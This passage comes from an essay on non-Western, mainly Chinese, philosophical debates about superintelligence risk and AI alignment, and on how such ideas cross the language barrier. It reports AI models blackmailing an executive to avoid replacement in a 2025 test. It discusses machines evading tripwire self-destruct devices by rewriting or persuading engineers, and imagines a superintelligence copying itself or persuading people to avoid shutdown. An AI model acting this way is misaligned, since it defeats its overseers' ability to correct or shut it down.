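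Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He coded statements as numbers, so that statements about proofs in arithmetic could be written in arithmetic itself. Zhao calls a machine with free will and the power to reflect on itself a "super Turing machine". Zhao writes that such a machine could change its own program and society's rules to suit its needs. If it also invented a language as rich as human language, it could redefine every program it ran on.

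Gotthard Günther had used similar logic to reach the opposite conclusion, that no engineer could design a machine that thinks in a language containing the word "I". His argument does not apply to Zhao's machine, because that machine invents its own language.

However, ordinary computers can already operate on their own programs. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain and use its own complete text. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, writing in English, described a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change serves its present goal. It would run on an ordinary computer and would not need free will. The ability Zhao fears may therefore not require a new kind of machine.

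A machine built to Schmidhuber's design could also rewrite itself without rebelling. It would change its methods freely but would normally keep its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave. Zhao has to explain where a machine would get needs that conflict with people's, because the ability to reflect does not give it any.

### Three conditions for safety

Zhao proposed three safeguards. The first is practically unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and superintelligence do not compete for it. The second is a built-in device that destroys any AI that tries to change its programming. The third is a new political order for the world.

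Cheap energy would remove one motive for conflict, but probably not for long. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts. Thirteen doublings of present use would take nearly all of that sunlight, which would happen in 65 years if use doubled every five years. A machine that calculates pi can always use more energy, and it also needs metal and land. Abundant energy also would not change a machine's reason to avoid being switched off.

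A self-destruct device works best against crude tampering, because a computer can easily check whether a protected file has changed. But a machine could leave the file alone and write a second program without the device, or persuade an engineer to remove it. A system that learns is also always changing, so its designers would have to decide which changes count as rewriting. Han (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), raises the similar problem that an AI that can upgrade itself might discard the moral rules people built into it. Bostrom had discussed devices like Zhao's in 2014, which he called "tripwires", and he also doubted that they would hold a superintelligence for long.

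Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that a "Gödel bomb" can fail. He would prefer a superintelligence that treats humanity as its highest end and therefore shuts itself down when people ask, which he compares to human self-sacrifice. Such a machine would be safer, but engineers who could reliably build it would already have solved the alignment problem, and Zhao wanted the bomb as a safeguard in case they had not.

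Zhao calls his political order *tianxia*, "all under heaven", after an ancient Chinese idea of a world that belongs to everyone and has no outsiders. It would have the authority to stop dangerous projects anywhere. One reason to want that authority is that voluntary restraint by most developers is not enough. If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of ignoring a safety rule in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40 per cent.

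However, an authority strong enough to stop every laboratory would be the political power most worth holding, and Zhao's proposal raises the question of who could correct it. The political scientist William Callahan argued in 2008 that *tianxia* could replace one kind of domination with another. States that do not trust one another may also take longer to build a world order than companies take to build a superintelligence. Bostrom proposed something comparable in English in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which considers effective global governance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation.

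### Should machines learn human values?

Zhao's most distinctive claim is that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because he thinks all hostility comes from them. Much alignment research aims to make AI safe by teaching it what people value, and Zhao seems to be warning that this would make it more dangerous.

Part of the conflict disappears once one distinguishes knowing what someone wants from wanting it oneself. The American computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, made this distinction in English in 2016. In their example, a robot that sees that someone wants coffee in the morning should help that person get it, without wanting to drink coffee itself. Zhao warns about machines that adopt human desires as their own, whereas these researchers wanted machines that help people satisfy theirs.

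Language models make the distinction harder to maintain because they are first trained to imitate human writing, which is full of ambition, jealousy and revenge. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers worked for a fictional company, and some blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. Zhao would say the models had learned to behave like threatened people, while Bostrom would say that any agent with a task has a reason to avoid being replaced. The tests do not show which explanation is right, and both may be, since a model could have a reason to stay in operation and also have learned from novels how blackmail works.

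It may also be impossible to teach an AI only peaceful values. People fight wars out of love for their children, their faith or justice, as well as out of greed. Metzinger's imagined machine ends humanity out of compassion. If Zhao is right about the source of hostility, an AI that cared about justice might attack those it judged unjust.

But a machine can harm people without being hostile to them. Zhao's condition about energy implies this, because two parties can compete for electricity without resenting each other. Keeping human values out of a machine would therefore remove hostility as a source of danger but leave the danger that Wiener and Bostrom described. It would also make the machine worse at avoiding harm, because the machine would have no standard for what counts as harm to people.

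The closest English counterpart to Zhao's warning is probably a 2018 essay by the American writer Brian Tomasik. He argued that an AI with almost the right values could cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people, because it would go on creating beings who can suffer. Tomasik and Zhao both think that partly succeeding in teaching an AI values can be worse than failing completely, but only Zhao's argument relies on the AI being hostile.

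### Qin's test for self-consciousness

Qin Zizhong, a philosopher at Hainan University, accepts Zhao's definition but objects that it describes only human self-consciousness. He says Zhao does not show how a machine would acquire self-consciousness or how anyone could test for it. He also thinks Zhao asks for too much, because a machine may need a language that can express enough things rather than everything.

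Qin's own test concerns how a machine weighs its task against its own condition. He imagines a robot forest ranger called Azhi, which has learned without supervision and makes two choices. Each option would help with the task but may damage the robot.

| Choice | Gain for the task | Damage to Azhi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: ruin its own program | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| First: work less efficiently | 6 | −1 | 5 |
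| First: avoid all damage | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, after working less efficiently | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second, after avoiding all damage | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Second, after doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot Azhi always ruins its program to complete the task, Qin concludes that it lacks self-consciousness. The two sensible paths each total 10 over both choices, but one does 1 point of damage to Azhi and the other does 3. Azhi passes Qin's test if it learns to take the less damaging path and ordinary people in its place would do the same.

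A programmer could make a robot pass Qin's test with one line of code telling it to choose the less damaging option when totals are equal. Qin would reply that Azhi has to learn the preference for itself. But if Bostrom is right, many goal-directed systems would learn to protect themselves, whether or not they can reflect on anything. Qin's test is therefore less useful as a test for a self than as a warning to developers that a robot has begun to spare itself at the expense of its task.

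Qin is cautiously optimistic, and he also appeals to Gödel. He reasons that AI is a formal system and therefore incomplete, while people owe their complexity to millions of years of evolution, which no program can fully reproduce. The argument has the same gap as Lucas's, because nobody has shown that people escape Gödel's limits. Qin also expected an AI that could work in many fields to be weaker in each than a specialised one, and weaker overall than a person. General language models are now at least as strong as specialised systems in much of mathematics and programming, and his prediction that they would be weaker overall than a person now looks doubtful too.

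### Marxists on who owns the machines

Several Chinese Marxists think that Zhao is afraid of the wrong thing. Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, quotes his statement that AI could bring the irreparable end of humanity as an example of the alarm he rejects. Yuan's argument has two parts:

1. What distinguishes people is practice, by which Marxists mean changing the world deliberately and being changed by it in turn. AI has no purposes, creates nothing new and does not know what it is doing. It is a product of human powers, a "machine 2.0", and so cannot rule people.
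2. AI does good or harm according to how people use it, and that depends on who owns it. Under capitalism it will throw people out of work, widen inequality and feed wars. Under socialism the remaining risks are small and controllable.

The first part of Yuan's argument looks weaker now. Yuan wrote that an AI cannot find a method beyond what its algorithm prescribes, but Claude found a counterexample for the invariant subspace problem that nobody had prescribed. Yuan could answer that Claude still did not understand its proof. That would be a claim about whether Claude is a subject, and a machine can get out of control without being one.

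The second part, which resembles Vieira Pinto's view, is right that owners' aims shape what machines do. Liu (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The civilising role of AI and the paradoxes of its development"), develops this idea from Marx's *Capital*. Liu argues that AI could give workers more free time but that private ownership turns that time into unemployment, and concludes that only public ownership can resolve this contradiction.

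But public ownership would not solve Wiener's problem of the badly stated purpose, because a ministry can give an AI a bad target as easily as a company can. A well-known cartoon in the Soviet magazine *Krokodil* showed a factory that had met its target weight of nails by making a single gigantic nail. States also race one another, and private companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot develop many of China's leading models, so the contrast between the two systems of ownership is less clear in practice than in Yuan's article.

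Yuan is less calm about extinction than he first appears. He writes that humanity could destroy itself if capitalist states use AI in weapons, possibly together with nuclear arms. Both he and Zhao think that AI could contribute to the end of humanity and that the remedy is political.

### People who change along with their machines

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, thinks pessimists compare a machine that keeps improving with a human who doesn't change. Han replies that people are still evolving, now deliberately, through gene editing, implants and links between brains and computers. He asks readers to imagine early humans debating whether to cook their food. Some would have objected that cooking would change their bodies and make some people cleverer than others, and Han says that if they had won, nobody would be here to discuss AI.

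The comparison shows that a change is not bad just because it alters human nature, but we can learn little from it about speed. Cooking spread over many thousands of years. Even a successful change to human genes takes about 20 years to produce an adult, while developers release new AI models every few months. Brain implants could be faster, but Han himself notes that somebody could build a backdoor into one and control the person's brain. Someone who keeps up with AI by letting it do more and more of the thinking may no longer be in control.

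Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, want people to prepare for living alongside other intelligent beings. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023), they distinguish two kinds of society. In the first, only one kind of advanced intelligence exists at a time, and each new kind wipes out its predecessor. In the second, several kinds coexist and benefit one another. Wang and Ma list nine possible members, including genetically enhanced people, cyborgs, robots, swarms and beings that exist only in virtual worlds.

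They also argue that human-level AI is impossible while superintelligence is possible. They reason that nobody could tell a human-level AI from human intelligence, so asking whether it exists is meaningless. They compare this to baldness, which has no sharp boundary although anyone can recognise a bald man. But a man who goes bald passes through the unclear cases on the way. And if nobody could tell a machine's intelligence from a person's, its makers would seem to have succeeded in building human-level AI.

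Their hope for coexistence rests on mutual benefit, which may not be enough. Suppose people can offer a superintelligence work worth 1 unit a year, while the land and power stations they use are worth 5 to it. Trade would benefit both sides, but the machine would gain more by taking everything, so it would choose trade only if something other than profit stopped it.

Wang and Ma instead want developers to give AI human compassion as early as possible, which they think would probably prevent extinction or enslavement. This is almost the reverse of Zhao's advice. They also want people to give up the principle that AI must only obey, and argue that a self-conscious AI could acquire moral standing by declaring it. They take this from Searle's theory of institutions, but in that theory a declaration works only if other people accept it. Giving up the demand for obedience before anyone knows whether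 the compassion is genuine would be very risky.

### Yang on the leap to superintelligence

Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, finds three breaks in what most forecasts treat as a single path from present AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. He compares the path to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. In his account, AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent, it becomes a knower in its own right, and it changes the nature of human existence.

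Steady progress can produce breaks of the first kind. Because errors add up over a long task, an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time seldom finishes 100 steps, but at 99.9 per cent it finishes about nine times in ten. That gain of less than two points turns an agent that someone must watch into one that they can leave alone. Safety tests on the earlier system may then be weak evidence about the later one. In 2022 Nate Soares made a related argument in English about a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not.

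Yang's third break is a reply to Zhao, who calls the change that AI brings an "upgrade of being", meaning that an invention opens up a new way of life, as writing did. Yang thinks "upgrade" suggests too much continuity and prefers "leap of being", after Søren Kierkegaard's "leap of faith". People trust today's AI conditionally, he writes, but they may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

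This describes a predicament better than it recommends a policy. Lem's ministers had already reached the point where they could only trust their machine, which suggests that people should avoid reaching it. Yang himself gives reasons for distrust when he imagines that a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to change their minds. Either of the last two responses would defeat the attempt to shut it down.

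### Do Chinese traditions make philosophers calmer?

The best-known explanation of Chinese attitudes to AI risk comes from Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation. From late 2017 the centre brought together Chinese philosophers and AI scientists. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2020), 17 thinkers contributed to the resulting Chinese book. An English edition followed in 2021.

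Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, gives three reasons why Chinese philosophers have panicked less than Western ones about threats to human existence:

1. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place people above the rest of nature. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so an AI could be one more kind of higher being. Buddhists regard people as only one of many kinds of sentient being.
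2. The *I Ching*, or "Book of Changes", teaches that everything is always changing, so uncertainty seems normal.
3. All three traditions tell people to examine and improve themselves first, and so to look for the source of the danger in human conduct.

Some contributors to the book fit this description. One Confucian chapter argues that AI will end humanity's claim to be special and that people should accept this. It takes two models for machine ethics from ancient philosophers. Mencius thought that people are born with compassion, which suggests giving a nursing robot an overriding rule against doing harm. Xunzi thought that people become good by learning society's rules, which suggests teaching machines rules as one teaches drivers the traffic code. Neither model includes a way to check that a machine has learned what it should.

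Other contributors fit this pattern less well. Zhao wrote the opening chapter, whose title calls endless technological progress a dangerous gamble. The computer scientist Zeng Yi, who wrote the last chapter, on a harmonious society of people and AI, signed the 2023 English-language statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By Song's own account, Confucians were the most worried group, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties central to their ethics.

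Outside the book, authors who are calm about superintelligence rarely give Song's reasons. Yuan relies on Marx, Qin on Gödel and evolution, and Han on confidence in human reason. Han wants to secure humanity's exalted position, which is the opposite of Song's first reason. He also complains that a doomsday mood has already formed, first of all among experts.

The traditions can support either attitude. In a story from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a gardener carries water in a jar although he knows a machine could do the work, because he believes ingenious devices give people scheming minds. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development from the Perspective of Science Culture*, use old maxims such as governing technique by the *dao*, the right way, to argue for restraint. Zhao based his demand for a world authority on *tianxia*. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*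 ("Digital and intelligent governance in the age of AI"), offers "Eastern wisdom" as a balance to modern anxiety. This is closer to Song's view, but her remedies also include global governance.

Accepting change is also a strange reason to be calm about extinction. Song quotes the German translator Richard Wilhelm, who wrote that the *I Ching* recognises no situation without a way out. That may help someone who has lost a job to a machine, but extinction would leave nobody to adapt.

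Song's reasons explain how some philosophers argue, but not a national mood. To test whether these traditions explain the mood, researchers would have to compare how many Chinese philosophers are alarmed among those trained in the traditions and those who were not. Kureha's objections to the theory of Japanese animism apply here too, since a striking tradition is easier to notice than an ordinary cause. Song mentions one such cause, that many Chinese philosophers did not believe machines would surpass people. Anyone in any country who shares that view will be calm about superintelligence, but the progress of 2026 gives them less reason to hold it.

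### How Zhao reached English readers

Jeffrey Ding translated Zhao's essay in June 2018, while he was a graduate student at Oxford. He also led China research at the Governance of AI Program, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the essay. He gave it a whole issue of his newsletter, partly to refute the idea that nobody in China was discussing the ethics of AI.

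Zhao's argument reached its most relevant English readers faster than any other in this history. Lem's *Summa Technologiae* took 49 years to appear in English, and the first volume of Anders's main work took 69. Zhao depended on a volunteer's translation, shared as an online document, whereas Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, writes about Chinese thought and technology largely in English. English readers can learn about Zhao's later work from the abstract of the 2019 essay and Zhou's review of the 2022 book, but these give his conclusions with little of the reasoning.

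Chinese philosophers cite English-language work on superintelligence much more often than the reverse. Wang and Ma take their definition of superintelligence from Bostrom. Han cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and uses Wilks's objections to Bostrom. Chinese philosophers could therefore answer the English-language arguments in detail, while an English reader would need to learn Chinese or find a translator to answer Qin or Yuan.

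## Attempts to bring other traditions into English-language alignment research, 2018 to 2026

English readers can also find Chinese and other non-Western ideas in alignment research written in English. Tan Zhi-Xuan, then an MIT doctoral student from Singapore, made the best-known case for including them in a 2020 talk to members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Zhi-Xuan said that alignment researchers worked in a "philosophical bubble" and listed five tendencies within it.

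| Tendency | What researchers tend to assume | What they tend to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Connectionism | Neural networks are the best way to store knowledge | Symbols, as in language or logic |
| Behaviourism | Systems can learn what they need from large amounts of data | Reasoning and planning |
| Humeanism | Desires and rewards move people to act | Commitments, intentions and principles |
| Decision theory | Being rational means maximising expected value | Argument, and asking what it makes sense to value |
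| Consequentialism | Value lies in outcomes | Duties, attitudes and agreements |

Zhi-Xuan attributed the first three to the success of deep learning and the last two to economics, computer science and effective altruism. But the neglected alternatives all have defenders who write in English, and a Kantian could have made much the same complaint. Zhi-Xuan also compared researchers who search only familiar philosophy to someone who looks for lost keys only under the streetlight.

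### Where Confucian and Buddhist thought might help

Zhi-Xuan's first example was social norms. Game theorists usually treat a norm such as bowing as a convention that helps people coordinate. Zhi-Xuan drew on the philosopher Kwong-loi Shun's reading of Confucius, in which such rites (*li*) do more than coordinate, because people could not express respect at all without some convention of this kind. If norms partly create what individuals want, an AI should not start by learning each person's wants and then adding them up.

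The second example was de Blanc's ontological crisis, in which an agent's picture of the world changes and its goal no longer fits. Madhyamaka, a school of Buddhist philosophy, holds that no description of the world is ultimately true, though some descriptions are better for relieving suffering. Zhi-Xuan suggested that an agent could likewise choose its concepts to serve particular ends. A machine with this freedom might redefine "harm" so that none of its plans count as harmful. Its ends are also stated in the concepts it is revising, and Zhi-Xuan acknowledged that nobody had a theory of how to revise ends and concepts together.

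The third was the experience of valuing things. Economists and AI researchers reduce admiration, boredom and love to preferences or rewards, whereas Buddhist, Jain and Vedic thinkers developed detailed methods for examining them. Zhi-Xuan cited a 2020 paper by Agarwal and Edelman, who drew on Buddhism to argue that a conscious machine would not suffer if it did not identify with its model of itself. Such identification is very similar to Metzinger's fourth condition for suffering.

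### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter about the field, agreed that alignment research would be too narrow if its job were to define the good and have a superintelligence maximise it. He thought its job was to make AI systems do specific tasks as people intend. For example, if a government asks an AI for policies on student debt, the AI should suggest sensible policies and not pursue its own plan. In his view, markets, laws and public pressure would settle what people use such systems for, as they do with other technologies. Shah admitted that most alignment researchers might not share his view of the field.

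Zhi-Xuan, posting online as xuan, answered that doing a task as people meant it takes common sense. Because common sense includes social and moral sense, Zhi-Xuan called it "irreducibly normative" and argued that building a machine with it might be about as hard as defining the good. Zhi-Xuan worried more about starting from the wrong idea of what values and rationality are than about choosing the wrong values.

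Shah replied that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics, and that a system that imitated people well would pick it up too. He also thought his approach could tolerate more mistakes, because a system that carries out limited tasks sensibly can be slightly wrong about many things, while one that maximizes a definition of the good needs that definition to be almost perfect.

Language models have since provided evidence for Shah's view of learning. They absorbed much common sense from text, including manners and morals, before anyone had settled a theory of ethics. Claude's workarounds on real websites also fit his account of the problem, since people could see that the workarounds were wrong without Confucian or Buddhist insight.

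Zhi-Xuan's answer is more convincing for open-ended tasks. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether her father should move into a care home. The right help depends partly on what a daughter owes her father, and an assistant that compares only costs and medical outcomes has already taken a position on that. Developers of general assistants must decide how their systems handle millions of such requests, so they cannot leave every question about values to markets and governments.

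### From the talk to "Beyond Preferences"

Four years later, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, turned part of this criticism into a research programme. They attack four assumptions:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, a single number that ranks outcomes.
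3. Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences added together.

Their argument against the first is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and that some values do not fit on one scale. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security under a dictatorship may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it must rank one option higher or rank both equally.

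Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI with the standards of its role instead. They point out that companies already do something like this, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. In their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person and refuses to harm others. They say the standards for each kind of system should be negotiated by the people it affects.

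They also consider an assistant that earns reward across many tasks. It has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests, because those bring more reward. They suggest giving it complete preferences within each task but none between tasks, so that it has no reason to prefer one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this into large systems.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people cannot agree on standards, we use standards those people would hypothetically accept. But someone has to work out what people would accept, and a company that does this for its own product has an interest in the answer.

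### Which of these ideas came from outside English

Very little in the paper can be traced to a non-Western source, and it does not mention Confucianism or Buddhism. Its claim that people's goals change with their roles, for example between parent and worker, rests on the work of the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Much of its case that values do not fit on one scale rests on Anderson and another American philosopher, Ruth Chang. It cites economists, social scientists and computer scientists on how norms influence preferences. The idea of negotiated standards comes from the social contract theories of John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and David Gauthier.

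Anderson was already important in the talk. Zhi-Xuan had grown up finding much Confucian thought pointless and oppressive, and came to accept the idea about norms partly after finding something similar in Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). A close counterpart to the Confucian claim had therefore been available in English for 27 years, so the idea was not missing, but alignment researchers had neglected Anderson as well as Confucius.

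The Confucian reading may still have helped Zhi-Xuan notice what the field lacked. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Zhi-Xuan described being a "postcolonial thinker" who distrusts relying on Western philosophy alone for ideas about alignment. The host praised the work for combining Eastern and Western traditions, which describes the talk much better than the paper. Zhi-Xuan told him that many ideas fail to reach technical researchers because they haven't been translated out of the language of philosophers.

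The Cognitive Revolution also covers Ninell Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiment on norms. Simulated agents watch one another and infer a rule when others pass up something they would normally take. For example, an agent might think there is a 10 per cent chance of a rule against picking apples from a certain tree. It expects a passer-by to leave the apples 20 per cent of the time without a rule and 95 per cent of the time with one. After three passers-by leave them, the agent should be about 92 per cent sure that the rule exists. In the simulations, agents that learned and followed rules this way avoided using up shared resources, and the rules lasted across generations.

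Agents can learn norms this way, but they treat them as useful rules, much as game theorists do. The experiment has no counterpart to the Confucian idea that a rite makes respect possible. An agent that copies whatever others do would learn a cruel rule as readily as a fair one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on its criticism in a review of 94 alignment papers, most of which leave "values" undefined and rely on preferences instead. The Munich research institute IEAI (2026) also cites the paper for the point that developers of most widely used systems assume that matching people's preferences also matches their values. The version of the programme that spread was the one that drew on English-language philosophy.

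### Rites instead of rights

Other authors draw explicitly on these traditions. In "Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?" (2023), the business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler argue that rights make people and robots rivals with competing claims. They prefer the Confucian idea of giving each participant a role with obligations. A hospital robot, for example, would have duties as a member of the ward team, and its colleagues would treat it with courtesy. The argument does not require robots to have feelings, because Kim and Strudler think people degrade themselves when they mistreat robots made in the human image.

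That is also its weakness, because a role would give robots little protection if they could suffer. Servants in many societies have had well-defined roles and cruel masters, and people need rights most when those around them stop behaving well.

Ruchen Wen and colleagues tested a related idea in 2021. They compared robots that appealed to general rules with robots that appealed to people's roles, to see which better encouraged people to meet the expectations of those roles. The results suggested that appeals to roles may work better when people also reflect on their roles. The study did not test whether roles would keep a powerful AI under control.

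Remonstrance may be a more useful Confucian idea for that purpose. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that children may gently object to their parents' actions, but should remain respectful and obedient if the parents refuse to listen. An AI that behaved like this would state its objections but remain corrigible. Other Confucian texts set limits to obedience, and Xunzi says one should follow the Way rather than one's ruler. Confucians therefore argued about when a subordinate should refuse an order, a question that designers of AI systems also face.

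### Contemplative alignment

In 2025 the Australian cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues proposed building four principles from contemplative traditions, mainly Buddhism, into AI:

1. **Mindfulness:** the system monitors itself and notices when it has picked up an unintended goal.
2. **Emptiness:** it holds its beliefs and goals loosely.
3. **Non-duality:** it does not draw a sharp line between itself and others.
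4. **Boundless care:** it tries to reduce all suffering.

They tested the idea by asking a language model to reflect on the principles before answering. On a benchmark of responses to hazardous requests, its scores rose by 0.96 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical answer with the prompt beat about 83 per cent of those without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, cooperation rose by more than seven standard deviations.

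An effect that large mainly means the model followed its instructions very consistently. A model that has just been asked to care about everyone will probably cooperate, and a plain request to be considerate might work just as well. The test also provides little evidence about a system that understands the principles but ignores them when they get in the way of a task. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that prompts are not enough and suggest building the principles into the system's training and design.

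The principles could also undermine one another. A machine that holds all its goals loosely might give up the goal of protecting people. Boundless care could lead a machine to conclude, as Metzinger imagined, that people would be better off not existing. Most Buddhists would reject that conclusion, but their reasons depend on teachings about rebirth, compassion and killing that the four principles leave out.

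### Ubuntu and care

*Ubuntu* is a southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other people. In a 2020 paper, the Zimbabwean-born researcher Sabelo Mhlambi argued that AI inherited a Western view of people as separate, rational individuals, and that this view makes it easier to overlook the harm automated systems do to communities. He wanted designers to start from people's relationships instead.

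In 2021 Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, drew on African ethics to give four reasons why AI should not maximise utility, which he summed up as human dignity, group rights, family first and self-sacrifice. If a man asked whether to spend his savings on his mother's operation or on treating three strangers, an AI that maximised utility would tell him to help the strangers. Metz would say that the man owes more to his mother because of their relationship.

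Neither Mhlambi nor Metz built a system to test. The argument about family has a well-known counterpart in English-language philosophy. In 1976 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that a man who stopped to ask whether morality permitted him to save her would have "one thought too many".

Relational ideas have also reached alignment research through the ethics of care. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, proposes designing AI to sustain relationships among people, between people and AI, and among AI systems. It draws on the American political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care and on the work of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and it aims to supplement existing approaches to alignment. As with "Beyond Preferences", the conclusion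 resembles one from another tradition, but much of the argument comes from English-language philosophy.

### Hui's cosmotechnics

Yuk Hui thinks it is too late to add values to a technology once it is finished. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that all peoples make tools, but each within its own picture of the cosmos and of how to live. He calls this union of cosmic and moral order through technical activity "cosmotechnics". One of his examples is the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, for whom skill means following the Way rather than getting the most out of a blade. The cook's knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he cuts only through the gaps between an ox's joints.

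If Hui is right, a company that sells the same assistant everywhere with a Chinese or Brazilian "values setting" has not changed the main choice it made, which was to build a general system for carrying out whatever people ask. Hui wants many kinds of technology, but he also warns against a nationalist return to tradition.

Hui does not describe an AI built on a different cosmotechnics, so it is hard to tell how such a system would behave. If it pursued long-term goals, Bostrom's argument about shutdown would apply to it, whatever cosmology its makers held. Hui's idea would matter most for safety if it led someone to build useful systems without such goals. But a society that chose a gentler technology might have to buy or copy its rivals' systems to defend itself.

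### Traditions as slogans

Critics can object that such proposals turn long arguments into slogans. When Shah summarised the 2020 talk for his newsletter, xuan asked him to write "certain interpretations of Confucian philosophy" instead of "Confucian philosophy", because the tradition is not a monolith. The same caution applies to *ubuntu*, since a design principle taken from "I am because we are" would leave out a dispute about the idea itself. In 2013 the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that *ubuntu* suited small, close communities and that elites had revived it for political purposes. Metz replied in defence of *ubuntu*.

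One way to test a proposal is to replace the foreign word with plain English and see how much of the argument is lost. Most of Kim and Strudler's argument survives when "rites" becomes "roles and courtesies". Replacing "emptiness" with "hold your goals loosely" loses the Buddhist reasons for thinking that nothing has a fixed nature, which might have helped an engineer decide which goals a machine should hold loosely and which it should keep. The rites proposal could therefore be made without Confucius, but the contemplative proposal needs to draw on more of Buddhism than it does.

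Another commenter on Zhi-Xuan's talk objected that no existing philosophy was likely to solve the technical problems of alignment, because nobody had written it with those problems in mind. He thought this applied equally to English-language philosophy and Buddhism. Older texts can still supply distinctions and cases, such as those in the *Analects* on refusing an order, but someone has to turn them into a design and test it.

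### Translation out of English

Alignment writing has moved more easily from English into other languages. Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", circulated in 2006 and published in 2008, is available in Chinese and in a Russian translation by Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk. The paper argues that an AI could destroy people without hating them, so Chinese readers had access to an answer to Zhao's warning about human values. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in German in 2014 and in Chinese in 2015.

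Some effective altruists were wary of translating their work. In a 2018 essay, "Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages", Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that first impressions are hard to undo, so a poor translation or a badly chosen message could damage the movement's prospects in a country for years. He advised starting with a few people who knew both the ideas and the local culture well and could adapt the message. Volunteers in several countries went on translating.

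Todd worried that ideas would lose meaning when translated out of English, much as critics of Confucian or *ubuntu* slogans worry about ideas brought into it. His caution made sense for a movement's public message but suits research less well, because philosophers cannot correct an argument they cannot read, and even a flawed translation can provoke a useful reply.

Effective altruist groups later became more interested in translation. From about 2022, the organisation Tlön translated writing on effective altruism and existential risk into Spanish and then into other languages. Much less effort seems to have gone into translating the replies into English, and even Zhao's essay depended on a volunteer translator.

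## Measuring the language barrier in philosophy and alignment research

Publishers and volunteers have translated more alignment writing out of English than into it, but the number of translations doesn't show how much they are used. Citations are a better measure of use. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues counted citations by hand in leading philosophy journals for *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (2018).

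### What philosophers cite

Schwitzgebel and colleagues started with the twelve highest-ranked journals in a 2013 poll on a philosophy blog, including *Mind* and *Ethics*. They took the latest issue of each as of September 2016, or all of that year's articles for one journal that publishes few. The 93 research articles contained 3,556 citations. A coder who knew the history of philosophy recorded each cited work's original publication date and language, so an English edition of Kant counted as German. Automatic searches can mislead because philosophers often cite translations without labeling them as translations.

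| Cited work first appeared | In English | In another language | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1850 | 12 | 51 | 19% |
| 1850–1945 | 61 | 30 | 67% |
| 1946–1999 | 1,228 | 8 | 99% |
| 2000–2016 | 2,165 | 1 | almost 100% |

Overall, 97 per cent of the citations were to works first written in English, and 68 of the 93 articles cited nothing else. The only other languages were ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian. Nobody cited a work first written in Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Polish, Japanese or Chinese.

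At least 27 per cent of the journals in PhilPapers, a large philosophy database, are not in English, so a shortage of philosophy in other languages does not explain why so few foreign works are cited. A shortage of translations explains only part of it. Translations counted as foreign works, so the nine post-war citations include any to English editions of Foucault or Jonas. Philosophers could have read many such books in English but rarely cited them.

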